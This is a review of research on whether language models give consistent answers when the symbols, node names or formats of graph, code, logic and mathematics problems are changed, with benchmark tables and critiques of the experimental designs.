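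The researchers tested three pairs of models: general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters; the G1 models, which Guo and colleagues made by training Qwen further on graph tasks; and OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, which reason before they answer. The test covered 49 tasks with 100 graphs each and left out the isomorphism task. In the original format, the G1 models averaged 63% and 69%, and the Qwen models 24% and 34%.

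### What fine-tuning did to relabelling

To test relabelling, the researchers randomly renamed each graph's nodes ten times and sorted the edges afterwards, so that a shuffled list could not affect the result. For tasks with numerical answers, they measured the spread of a model's answers over the ten versions as a fraction of the task's answer range, which would be zero for an invariant model. If the answers to a task range over 20 units and a model's replies for one graph run from 4 to 9, the spread is 5/20, or 0.25.

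G1's answers generally varied less than Qwen's, mostly because G1 was right more often, and a model that is always right gives the same number every time. Fine-tuning reduced the spread without a real gain in accuracy only on some of the hardest tasks.

But relabelling lowered G1's accuracy more than Qwen's on some tasks. In one of these, maximum bipartite matching, edges run only between two groups of nodes, and the model must find as many joined pairs as possible without using any node twice. In the original data, nodes 1 to some number x always form one group, and the remaining nodes form the other. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning taught G1 to rely on this pattern, which random relabelling removes. The gpt-oss models also lost accuracy on several easy tasks.

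So fine-tuning made the answers more consistent overall, but it may also have taught the model a new dependence on how the training graphs were numbered. The average spread can fall even if the model has become dependent on that numbering in some tasks.

### When the edges move

Changes to the edges had larger effects. The table shows the smaller G1 model's percentage accuracy with the node names unchanged. The shuffled results are averages over ten random orders.

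| Task | Sorted edge list | Shuffled edge list | Adjacency list | Adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the edges | 97 | 83 | 11 | 7 |
| List a node's neighbours | 95 | 75 | 100 | 4 |
| Pair nodes from two groups | 73 | 15 | 40 | 4 |
| Visit nodes in breadth-first order | 91 | 94 | 98 | 7 |

Shuffling hurt the search for neighbours, as expected given the extra work, but made no real difference to breadth-first search, which visits nearer nodes first. The adjacency list was the best format for finding neighbours and a very poor one for counting edges. It lists every edge twice, once for each end, so a model that counts entries gets double the right number.

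In another test that supports this explanation, the researchers wrote each edge in both directions in an ordinary edge list and said so in the prompt. The smaller G1 model's accuracy at calculating density, the share of possible edges that a graph has, fell from 90% to 12%. It had probably learned to count pairs, which works only when each pair is a different edge. The untuned Qwen model's accuracy fell from 34% to 1%, so the error existed before fine-tuning, which did not remove it.

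### Notation, size and unfamiliar tasks

To test the effect of syntax, the researchers compared the original plain text with JSON and with code for two Python libraries, NetworkX and PyG. The standard deviation of a model's accuracy on a task across the four formats averaged about 10 percentage points for the two G1 models, 6 for the Qwen models, 5.4 for the smaller gpt-oss model and 3.5 for the larger one. The G1 models did best on average in the format of their training data, while the larger Qwen model did slightly better with JSON.

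Most of the variation came from PyG, which changes more than the notation. It stores a graph as an edge index, so the model has to match positions in two long lists to read an edge. It also lists each edge twice. PyG's poor results therefore don't show that changing the notation alone hurts performance.

The larger untuned models were more accurate and more robust, but size may not be the reason. The gpt-oss models also come from a different developer and reason before answering, and the experiment did not vary these factors separately. They were also slower. The 120-billion-parameter model took 32 seconds per request on one processor, or 7 seconds on two, while the smallest Qwen model took half a second.

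Fine-tuning did not reliably help with unfamiliar tasks. The researchers added 12 problems about spectral quantities, numbers calculated from a graph's matrix that describe, for instance, how heat would spread through the graph. The larger G1 model beat its Qwen counterpart on 7 of the 12. On the hardest group, its average error was 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 51 for Qwen. But on the tasks where it improved most, always guessing the average answer would have done as well or better. The smaller G1 model did worse than its Qwen counterpart on both the medium and hard groups.

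### Answering a question and changing a graph

A correct answer to one question shows only that the model handled the part of the graph relevant to that question. *GraphARC* (Peltonen, Rønberg and colleagues, 2026) tests more of the graph by asking models to write out a whole new one. Each task shows two or three graphs before and after a change, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to another graph. One rule colours every node on the shortest path between two marked nodes, and another removes all nodes with exactly three neighbours.

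Peltonen and colleagues also asked the models questions about the same material, such as how many blue nodes the given graph has and how many the changed graph will have. Most models did better on these questions than on producing the complete graph, a difference the researchers call a comprehension-execution gap. Most also did better on questions about the visible graph than on questions about the one they had to infer.

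Some gap would arise even if a model understood the rule perfectly, because the output counts as correct only if every node and edge is right. A model that colours each node correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 15 nodes of a graph right only 63% of the time. A question about the same graph needs one short answer, which may also be easier to guess. The gap shows that success on questions is a poor guide to success on whole graphs, but it doesn't prove that understanding and execution are separate abilities.

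On graphs of 5 to 15 nodes, the models that reason at length did much better. GPT-4.1-nano, which answers at once, produced 12% of the graphs correctly, compared with 81% for o3-mini and about 91% for GPT-5. GPT-5 made no errors on 13 of the 21 rules but scored only 58% when it had to colour all nodes with three neighbours. Accuracy fell on larger graphs. These results don't measure the effect of relabelling, because the node numbers stay the same within each task.

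### Rewarding a model for recovering the graph

Yuan and colleagues' GRAIN system splits a graph problem into two steps. A language model reads the text and writes the graph in a fixed format, and ordinary software then runs the appropriate algorithm. The software's result doesn't depend on the node names, so errors due to naming can only enter when the model reads the problem or reports the answer.

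Training used 2,160 graphs, each written in eight versions: four kinds of name, in both a plain description and a story. The model first learned from worked examples. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. If E is the set of edges in the true graph and Ê the set that the model wrote down, the reward for structure is

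$$s = \frac{|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|E \cup \hat{E}|},$$

the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose the true graph is the four-cycle with edges 0-1, 0-3, 1-2 and 2-3, and the model writes 0-1, 0-3, 1-2 and 0-2. Three edges are in both sets and five in at least one, so s is 0.6. In graphs with distances, an edge with the wrong distance counts as a wrong edge. The total reward is

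$$R = r_{\text{answer}} + s,$$

where the other term rewards a correct final answer. Output in the wrong format gets a penalty instead.

Before comparing edges, the training program translates the names in the text back to the original graph's nodes. If a story calls the nodes Knights Market and Dragons Gate, the model can use those names and still earn the full reward. The program scores each version separately and never checks whether two renamed versions get the same answer. Training encourages invariance only because all eight versions have the same correct graph.

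The finished system, built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved 96% of the test problems. The same model scored 37% after training on examples that didn't use software and 89% after training on examples that did. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving the calculation to software, and reinforcement learning added about 7 points.

Yuan and colleagues also trained versions without individual parts of the method. Without varied names, accuracy fell from 97% to 79%, and its standard deviation across the naming schemes rose from about 0.7 to 5.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that training on renamed graphs can make a model less dependent on names, at least for reading graphs from text. Without the structure reward, the model still recovered about 95% of the edges but got the whole graph right only 63% of the time, compared with 97% for the full system.

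It is less clear how well the improvement carries over to new material. In the main results, GRAIN scored 88% on stories and names that had not appeared in training, and the version trained only on examples scored 73%. But an appendix reports 81% for GRAIN on 960 questions of this kind. That would be a fall of 14.5 points from the ordinary test, nearly as large as the simpler version's 15.8, although the questions may not be the same.

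The method needs the correct graph for every training problem and a suitable algorithm for every task. The system averaged 44 seconds per question. The same training brought a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to only 47%. GRAIN's results are also little evidence of whether a language model can reason about a graph by itself, since software does the reasoning.

### Describing each node's position with a colour

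Zangari and colleagues left the model unchanged and added information to the prompt. Their program uses a version of colour refinement to describe each node's place in the graph. Take the triangle with a tail, with edges 0-1, 0-2, 1-2 and 0-3. All nodes start with the label 1. The program lists each node's own label and the sorted labels of its neighbours, puts these lists in order and numbers them:

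| Node | Own label; neighbours' labels | New label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1; 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1; 1, 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1; 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

Another round changes nothing, so the program stops. It then spreads the labels over part of the colour spectrum, which might make node 3 red, nodes 1 and 2 green, and node 0 cyan. The prompt gives the graph as an adjacency list, followed by the colour of each node and, in some versions, its label. The idea is that training on ordinary text teaches a model that some colours are more alike than others, but teaches it nothing similar about arbitrary numbers.

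These colours depend only on the graph's structure, so a renamed node keeps its colour. However, the prompt still contains the names, and the researchers did not test whether the answers became more stable under relabelling. The colours also don't help distinguish graphs that colour refinement cannot tell apart, such as the six-cycle and the two triangles.

Compared with the plain numbered version, adding labels and colours raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 89.5% to 93.0% on the cycle check and from 33.3% to 36.6% on maximum flow, but lowered it slightly on shortest paths and triangle counting. The gain on maximum flow was larger in sparse graphs of 50 to 100 nodes, where accuracy rose from 2.5% to 16.5%. With GPT-3.5, accuracy on shortest paths fell from 13.8% to 9.8%.

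We cannot credit the gains to the colours alone, because the plain prompt listed the edges as pairs and the coloured one used an adjacency list. *Lost in Serialization* found that such a change in format can itself alter accuracy substantially. A prompt with the same adjacency list but no colours would have separated the two effects. Computing the colours takes little time, but listing one for every node lengthens the prompt, which the researchers suspect made triangles harder to count.

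### Building in indifference to order

Researchers can also change the model itself so that order cannot affect the answer. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) did this for multiple-choice questions, where many models give different answers when the options are reordered. They suggest that the same design could treat a graph as a set of edges.

Language models process text with attention, a step that updates each token using information from other tokens. Models normally get the order of tokens from a code for each token's position and a mask that limits each token to information from earlier tokens. Set-LLM changes both the position codes and the mask. Applied to an edge list, it would number the tokens of every edge from the same starting position, so no edge would come first, and it would block information from passing directly between the tokens of different edges.

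This second change is necessary because equal positions alone don't show which two nodes an edge connects. The edge lists (0-1, 2-3) and (0-3, 2-1) both have 0 and 2 on the left and 1 and 3 on the right, so without the new mask, the model could not tell the two graphs apart.

The proof that order no longer matters is short. Let X be a table with one row of numbers per token, A the attention weights, and W a table of learned numbers. One attention step computes AXW. Reordering the edges multiplies X by a permutation matrix P, which moves the rows, and turns A into PAPᵀ. Since PᵀP has no effect, the step now gives

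$$(PAP^{\top})(PX)W = P(AXW).$$

These are the same rows as before in a different order. The answer draws on all of them together, so it stays the same.

On a set of science questions, Google's small Gemma 2B model averaged 56% over all orders of the options after fine-tuning, but scored 27% with the worst order for each question. The Set-LLM version scored 65% in both cases. Across five models and four sets of questions, Set-LLM beat the ordinary version in 18 of 20 comparisons with random orders and in all 20 with the worst order.

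Running an ordinary model on every order of the options and taking a majority vote also removes the dependence on order, but four options require 24 runs. On the science questions this took 8,621 seconds, compared with 365 for Set-LLM. However, Set-LLM needs further training to adapt to the changed positions and mask. Egressy and Stühmer also had to test it with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, since rounding errors could otherwise make the result depend on the order.

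For graphs, Set-LLM's guarantee would cover only the order of the edges. Writing 1-0 instead of 0-1 would still change the order of tokens within an edge, and renaming the nodes would still change their embeddings. Information could pass between edges only through tokens outside the list, which might make it harder for the model to follow a path. Nobody appears to have tested Set-LLM on graphs. Software can remove differences in names and order before the model reads the graph, by giving all isomorphic graphs the same canonical labelling.

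## Does the same failure appear in code, logic and mathematics?

Language models also make mistakes when researchers change the symbols in programs and logical arguments. Weaker models often fail on most of the altered problems, while the best models in some tests lose almost no accuracy. The evidence from mathematics is less clear because well-known tests alter word problems by changing the numbers or adding sentences, which can make the problems harder.

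### Swapping two names in Python

Python's built-in functions include `len`, which returns the length of an object, and `print`, which displays something on the screen. A programmer can reassign these names. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps them, so displaying the length of `x` then requires `len(print(x))` instead of `print(len(x))`.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested whether models take into account a line of code that swaps the names of two built-in functions. They collected 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub, each with a description in words and at least two built-in functions, and added a line above each one to swap two of these built-in names. A model counted as right if it assigned a higher probability to a corrected version with the two names exchanged than to the original code, which ignores the swap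 and is therefore wrong.

No model ever favoured the correct version, so accuracy was zero at every size. Larger models in the GPT-3 and OPT families did worse only in that they favoured the wrong version more strongly. This preference changed little with size in the CodeGen models, whose training focused on code.

This experiment gives familiar names new meanings, so the old meanings can interfere. The comparison was also uneven, because the wrong version was real code and the right version was an edited copy of it. A model that had seen the original in training would assign it a higher probability whether or not the model could follow the swap.

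A second experiment partly avoids this problem. The researchers showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. Random guessing would score 50%, but Anthropic's Claude models of the time chose correctly in 10 to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in under 4%. The models could therefore tell the two versions apart, but they chose the one that fits the usual meanings. These models date from 2023, so their scores don't show how models from 2026 would perform.

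### Giving operators new meanings

Comparing swapped symbols with invented ones shows how much the old meanings interfere. *PLSemanticsBench* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made both changes to a small programming language based on C. Each prompt contained a program and formal rules defining every symbol. The model had to predict the final value of every variable, and an interpreter built from the same rules supplied the correct answers.

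In the swapped version, operators trade meanings, so + means subtraction and < means "greater than". The other version replaces the operators and keywords with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, an ancient alphabet that rarely occurs in training text. The table gives percentage accuracy on 162 short, human-written programs. The last four models reason at length before they answer.

| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
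|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, answer only | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with written steps | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with written steps | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Swapping the meanings of familiar operators lowered accuracy far more than using new symbols for every model that wrote out its steps, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was barely affected by either. QwQ solved 86% of the programs with symbols it had rarely seen, but only 7% of those with swapped operators. Its main difficulty was apparently setting aside the old meanings rather than looking up symbols in the rules. These figures are for rules written in a notation that breaks every calculation into its smallest steps. When the rules for the same language used a coarser notation, QwQ solved 71% of the swapped programs.

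The researchers found evidence against two simpler explanations: that the models could not read formal rules, and that rare characters made the prompt longer by taking up several tokens each. When asked to match rules to descriptions in words, choosing among five options, most models got nearly all of them right, even with altered symbols. To check the effect of token count, the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini with new symbols of one token each. Accuracy fell slightly, from 8.4% to 7.0% for immediate answers and from 21.8% to 19.3% with written steps.

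The swap may not have preserved the structure of each problem. The 2025 version of the paper describes changing the programs and the rules together, which would leave the result the same, but the 2026 version describes changing only the rules. In that case 5 + 3 would give 2, and a loop meant to run while i is at most 8 would run while i is at least 8. The program would do different work, which could account for some of the difference in accuracy. The new symbols don't have this problem, because each one does exactly what the operator it replaces did.

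Even Gemini was less accurate on longer programs. On randomly generated programs with a median length of almost 800 lines, it scored 69% with the usual symbols, 47% with new ones and 39% with swapped ones. GPT-5-mini scored 55%, 23% and 17% respectively. A model's accuracy can therefore seem unaffected by notation on short programs but still depend on it on harder ones.

Another task required the model to give the complete sequence of rules and variable values at every step. Gemini got 32% of the short programs entirely right with the usual symbols and 35% with either change to the symbols. Its accuracy was low in every version and hardly depended on the symbols.

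### Finding errors in altered programs

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asked an easier question about the same language. The model had to decide whether a program runs without error and, if not, which rule it breaks. The researchers made five faulty copies of each of 491 valid programs. One copy divides by zero, one computes a remainder with zero as the divisor, and one uses an undeclared variable. The other two contain the command `break` or `continue` outside a loop, where it has no meaning. A model that always answered "valid" would score 17%.

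This time the researchers rewrote the programs to fit the altered rules, so each program still did the same thing. On the short programs, the median loss was 19 percentage points with swapped operators and 32 with new symbols. This looks like the opposite of the earlier result.

The choice of errors probably explains much of the reversal. The swap left `break`, `continue` and the remainder sign unchanged, so only one of the five errors, division by zero, looked different. Because `*` now meant division, this error took the form `3045 * 0`, which is harmless if `*` is read as multiplication. Marinov and colleagues found that models recognised it less often after the swap. A model that missed every division by zero but made no other mistakes would score 83%, and the three strongest models scored between 71 and 81%. The new symbols also replaced `break` and `continue`, and the models had particular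 trouble with the errors involving those two keywords.

Models also differ in which change lowers their scores more, which the median doesn't show. With the rules in small steps, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, a reasoning model, fell from 98% to 71% with swapped operators and to 88% with new symbols. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which wrote out its steps, fell from 97% to 78% with swapped operators and to 68% with new symbols. A test shows the effect of a swap only if the task depends on the swapped symbols.

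Both models' most common mistake on the short programs was to call a faulty program valid, which is a silent failure. DeepSeek-Qwen did this 549 times and Qwen2.5-Coder 779 times, out of 5,832 answers each.

### Renaming the terms of a logical argument

Logic allows a clean test because the validity of an argument depends only on its form. An argument's premises entail its conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, give this example:

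- All social media applications have chat features or video features.
- TikTok is a social media application.
- Therefore, TikTok has chat features or video features.

Write S for "is a social media application", C for "has chat features", V for "has video features" and t for TikTok. The premises are then

$$\forall x\,(S(x) \rightarrow C(x) \lor V(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad S(t).$$

The first holds for every x, so it holds for t, which gives S(t) → C(t) ∨ V(t). Together with S(t), this yields the conclusion C(t) ∨ V(t).

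If we replace S, C and V with P, Q and R, and t with a, the argument becomes "everything with property P has property Q or property R, and a has property P, so a has property Q or property R." The same two steps prove it. In general, any situation that made the renamed premises true and the renamed conclusion false would do the same to the original argument once the old names were put back, so renaming can't change whether the premises entail the conclusion.

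Zhou and colleagues took problems from three collections of logic questions and altered them in 20 ways that preserve the logic. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" for each original and its altered copy, and a different answer for the copy counted as a violation. Of the 3,091 pairs in the sample, 400 tested renaming, half with new names for individual things and half with new names for properties or relations. The table gives the violation rates, in per cent, for renaming and two other groups of changes.

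| Model | Renamed terms | Altered premises | Altered conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 39.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 31.8 | 10.6 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.3 | 16.1 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 35.0 | 15.9 | 32.2 |
| o4-mini | 27.8 | 14.4 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 36.5 | 21.9 | 40.2 |

Some changes reordered the premises, repeated one or added an irrelevant one. Others added a double negation to the conclusion, or a phrase such as "or five times five equals one", which is false and so doesn't affect whether the conclusion is true.

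These rates don't measure the effect of the names alone. A model may give two different answers to an identical question, especially when the experimenter can't turn off its randomness, as with the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner. The altered copies also differed in wording, because a language model wrote them from logical formulas, while the originals used the English of the question collections.

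The copies with altered premises went through the same translation, so they give a rough estimate of both effects. Renaming produced 13 to 21 percentage points more violations than altering the premises, depending on the model. That difference is substantial, but some of it may arise because sentences about properties P, Q and R are harder to follow than ordinary English. Altering the conclusions caused about as many violations as renaming, so renaming is not the only difficulty.

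A model sometimes changes an answer that was already wrong. Across all 20 kinds of change, GPT-5.2 answered the two versions differently in 26.8% of pairs. In 16.5% of all pairs, it got the original right and then changed its answer, so in roughly four out of ten of these violations its original answer was already wrong. Worked examples with written reasoning lowered its overall violation rate to 18.6%, but lowered Llama's only from 25.4% to 23.1%.

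The researchers also checked whether the altered questions had the intended meaning. GPT-5.4 screened 360 violations and flagged 54, and human reviewers found a real fault in five of those. This gives an error rate of 1.4%, which excludes any faults GPT-5.4 missed because people reviewed only the flagged cases.

One question that exposed the renaming failure was originally about a text summarization model that uses machine learning. The tested model correctly answered "true" to the original, but answered "unknown" when abstract symbols replaced the meaningful terms. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it relied on the words rather than the logical structure. The result fits that conclusion, but the abstract version may also have been harder to read, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

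### New names and new numbers in mathematics

Changing a name in a word problem is different from changing a number. In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. The value rises by $120,000 to $200,000, so his profit is $70,000. If Josh becomes Maria, every step stays the same. If the price becomes $83,750, the method stays the same, but the arithmetic is harder and the profit is $75,625.

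GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) used templates to generate many versions of such problems. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes how it changed both numbers and proper nouns and compared a model's accuracy across the versions. To separate the effect of new names from that of new numbers, an experiment needs one set with only new names, one with only new numbers and one with both, all made from the same questions. The new numbers should be about as easy to calculate with as the old ones.

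Differences between versions also need a statistical test. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 problems, with independent errors. The standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 3$$

problems, or 3 percentage points. If the experimenter generates 50 versions of the test, the best and worst scores will typically lie about 13 points apart by chance. The spread will be smaller if some problems are much easier than others, but it will not disappear. A wide range of scores is therefore not enough to show that the model depends on particular names or numbers. The score on the original questions varies by chance too, so it may lie a few points above the average of the new versions even if the model never memorised them.

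Comparing each problem with its relabelled copy is more informative. If 12 answers in a test of 100 problems go from right to wrong and 8 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by four points. But a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time if both directions were equally likely. Chance would be a much less convincing explanation for a split of 60 to 40 in a larger test.

Rewriting a competition problem can also make it easier or harder, even when the new version is mathematically equivalent. For example, x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 are equivalent, but the solutions are easier to see in the second. Replacing x with t in either equation changes only the symbol, and a test of renaming should be limited to changes of this kind. Sun and colleagues also describe a test in which Huang and colleagues altered the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition-style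 problems. One set of changes left the original solution method usable, while the other made it fail. Comparing results on the two sets can show whether models apply a familiar method where it no longer works, but neither set was a simple renaming.

Sun and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems. In the problem about the house, one version adds that Josh "keeps running to exercise", and another that he "runs 60 meters each sprint". A single irrelevant sentence without numbers hardly affected most models. One with numbers lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 94.1% to 84.5%. When the irrelevant sentences outnumbered the original ones two to one, it scored 67.3%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, fell much less, from 97.4% to 95.7% and 93.9% under the same two conditions.

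This test adds sentences without changing the relations needed for the answer, so the reader has more to sort through. The researchers took the sentences with numbers from other word problems, while those without numbers were general statements about subjects such as physics, history and daily life. Sentences from another word problem are easier to mistake for part of the original, whether or not they contain numbers, so comparing the two kinds does not isolate the effect of numbers.

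The researchers also removed the final question from each problem and found that models still gave the expected answer in 20 to 40% of cases. They suggest that the models had memorised the problems. But in one problem, a reader who learns what Josh paid and how much the value rose could guess that the question is about profit. A test for memorisation would need problems whose missing question is hard to guess.

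### A harder problem that looks like a renamed one

In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast to design deterministic finite automata, but the study does not test renaming. A deterministic finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time. Each symbol determines which state the machine moves to next, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the string.

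All three succeeded on a textbook problem, accepting every string of a's and b's whose third-to-last symbol is a. All three failed when the a had to be fourth from last and "bb" could not occur before any a. Shelat and colleagues argue that the two problems need similar reasoning, and that the contrast suggests models retrieve familiar solutions.

But the second problem takes more work. The string could end at any point, so for the textbook problem the machine must always record which of the last three symbols were a's. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities, and the smallest correct machine has eight states. Moving the condition back by one place doubles this to 16. The rule about "bb" makes some combinations impossible but also requires the machine to track whether another a is still allowed. The smallest machine for the complete problem has 17 states, including one for strings that can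 no longer be accepted.

Each state needs one transition for a and one for b, so the total rises from 16 to 34. A model that got each transition right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole textbook machine right 72% of the time and the larger one 50% of the time. The larger machine would therefore be harder even for a system that had memorised neither, though this doesn't explain why all three models failed.

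The same caution applies to the full results. The models solved 84 to 90% of 90 problems from public sources, but only 21 to 59% of 180 new ones when the researchers asked for a direct answer. The new problems often combined several conditions or used long, deeply nested expressions, so novelty and difficulty changed together. A true renaming would keep the third-to-last condition and replace a and b with k and m. The size of the machine could not explain a failure on that version. The researchers could then separate the effect of difficulty by comparing the public problems with new ones that need the same number of states.

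### What the controlled comparisons have in common

The new-symbol tests in code and the renaming test in logic pair each problem with an altered copy. In both, the rules or premises in the prompt determine the answer, so a model doesn't need prior knowledge of the new symbols. Most models still lost accuracy or gave different answers. A preference for one of two labels might explain many of the "non-isomorphic" answers in the graph tests, but it can't explain the errors in the code tasks, which ask for variable values or a specific broken rule.

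The effect varies too much in size to be called a fixed weakness of language models. On short programs with new symbols, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost no accuracy with one way of writing the rules and 6 percentage points with the other. GPT-4o-mini with written steps lost about 40 points with both. On the long programs, even Gemini lost 20 points or more. Similar losses in code and logic make it plausible that relabelling contributes to the errors on graph isomorphism, but a model could lose accuracy for different reasons in each domain.

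## Do models attach what they have learned to familiar words and names?

Language models often do better when a problem uses familiar words, so some of what they learn seems to depend on those words. The effect can be large for famous puzzles and tasks common online, but it is small when researchers replace only the names in ordinary documents. Familiar wording is also a poor explanation for errors on random graphs, because a model is unlikely to have seen those graphs under any labelling.

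According to this explanation, models rely on memorised token associations, meaning knowledge they can use only when particular words, names or numbers appear. The knowledge might be an answer, such as the solution to a well-known riddle, or a procedure, such as how to decode a certain cipher. If new tokens replace the familiar ones, the model still has the knowledge but cannot use it.

### Knowledge in the weights and information in the prompt

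A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed while the model answers a question, and they contain everything it knows before it reads the prompt. The model has to use its weights to answer "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", but it has to use the prompt to answer "Mira gave the key to Tomas. Who has the key?", because it could not have learned that answer in training. Most tasks need both. In a graph isomorphism question, the prompt supplies the edges, but the weights must supply a method for comparing the two graphs.

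Training teaches a model both to store information in its weights and to use information from the prompt. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that a model in training predicts the next word of a passage, and its weights then change to make the actual next word more probable. If a sentence recurs in thousands of documents, storing its ending improves the prediction. If a character appears in only one story, storing the name helps little, and the model has to pick it up from earlier in the passage. Text full of repeated facts and stock examples therefore encourages the model to rely on its weights, while text that puts new names into recurring patterns encourages it to rely on the prompt.

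Renaming the terms of a problem leaves all the necessary information in the prompt but may remove the words that trigger what the model has learned. If models attach their knowledge to familiar words and names, their accuracy should fall after renaming.

### Common tasks and probable answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People in online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a longer, earlier version of their paper, McCoy and colleagues estimate that a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2. The same simple method decodes both, and a message in one cipher is a relabelled version of the same message in the other. Yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much better at decoding the shift of 13.

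The errors could be silent. With a shift of 12, which is also rare, the correct answer to one question was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," a fluent English sentence that a reader without the key would have no reason to doubt.

The comparison slightly favours the common cipher. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting by 13 gives the same result in either direction. A model that shifts the letters the wrong way therefore still gets the right answer with a shift of 13, but not with a shift of 2 or 12. But GPT-4 also did better on common versions of other tasks. Ordinary Pig Latin moves the first consonants of each word to the end and adds "-ay". GPT-4 translated 42% of sentences correctly into this version and 23% into a rare variant.

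The probability of the correct answer mattered too, even when the task stayed the same. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages with a shift of 13 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable that answer is as text. Suppose a model with an imperfect grasp of the cipher gives the correct but odd sentence a first factor 10 times as large as that of a wrong but ordinary one. If the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as probable in English, the wrong answer comes out 100 times as probable overall. A model with a perfect grasp of the cipher would give the wrong sentence a first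 factor of zero, so the second factor would not matter. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models calculate these two factors.

The model may apply the right procedure imprecisely and favour likely text where the result is uncertain, which is a different effect from failing to recall the procedure. The probability of the input had a weaker effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the cipher, it got 21% right if the original sentence was probable and 11% if it was improbable.

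Training a model to reason reduced these effects without removing them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model did about equally well on common and rare variants of the original tasks, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

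o1 may have scored equally on common and rare variants partly because those tasks were easy for it. On a harder sorting task, where every word began with the letter i, o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters. So a familiar form can reduce the number of tokens a model uses even when it barely changes accuracy.

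### Linda, Bob and the bunnies

Some problems are so famous that a single name may identify them. In the Linda problem, from a 1983 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a short biography describes Linda as a former student activist. The question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

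Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, gave models 500 new problems of this type, each preceded by the Linda problem as a worked example. They then changed "Linda" to "Bob" in the example and asked the same questions again. They use the term "token bias" for cases where an irrelevant change like this one predictably shifts the answers.

The table shows how many problems each model got right with only one of the two examples. If the name made no difference, the two counts in each cell should be about equal.

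| Model | Direct answer: only with Linda, only with Bob | Step by step: only with Linda, only with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110, 13 | 109, 12 |
| GPT-4o | 14, 18 | 64, 22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157, 73 | 151, 72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 253, 18 | 243, 15 |
| Mistral Large | 286, 18 | 275, 34 |

Using the name Linda instead of Bob helped significantly in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt that the researchers tried. This fits the explanation well, since Linda's name may call up what the model has stored about the fallacy, whereas with Bob the model has to learn from the example itself. The effect is not universal, because GPT-4o did not show it when answering directly. Bob also differs from Linda in gender, so testing a third name, such as Susan, would help to show whether Linda's fame caused the difference.

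Explicit hints, such as the name of the fallacy, also helped. With the weaker kind of hint, GPT-4 Turbo solved 386 of 800 problems that it otherwise got wrong, and failed 8 that it otherwise got right. The model had evidently learned something that it did not use without a cue. Unlike a change of name, however, a hint adds information.

Familiar names can also lower accuracy. Jiang and colleagues wrote 100 problems about celebrities, then replaced each famous name with an ordinary one, such as "Taylor Swift" with "Lauren". Accuracy tended to rise, perhaps because what a model has learned about the celebrity makes the wrong option look more plausible. The researchers write that the effect was significant in every case, but their table shows a significant effect for only 19 of 54 combinations.

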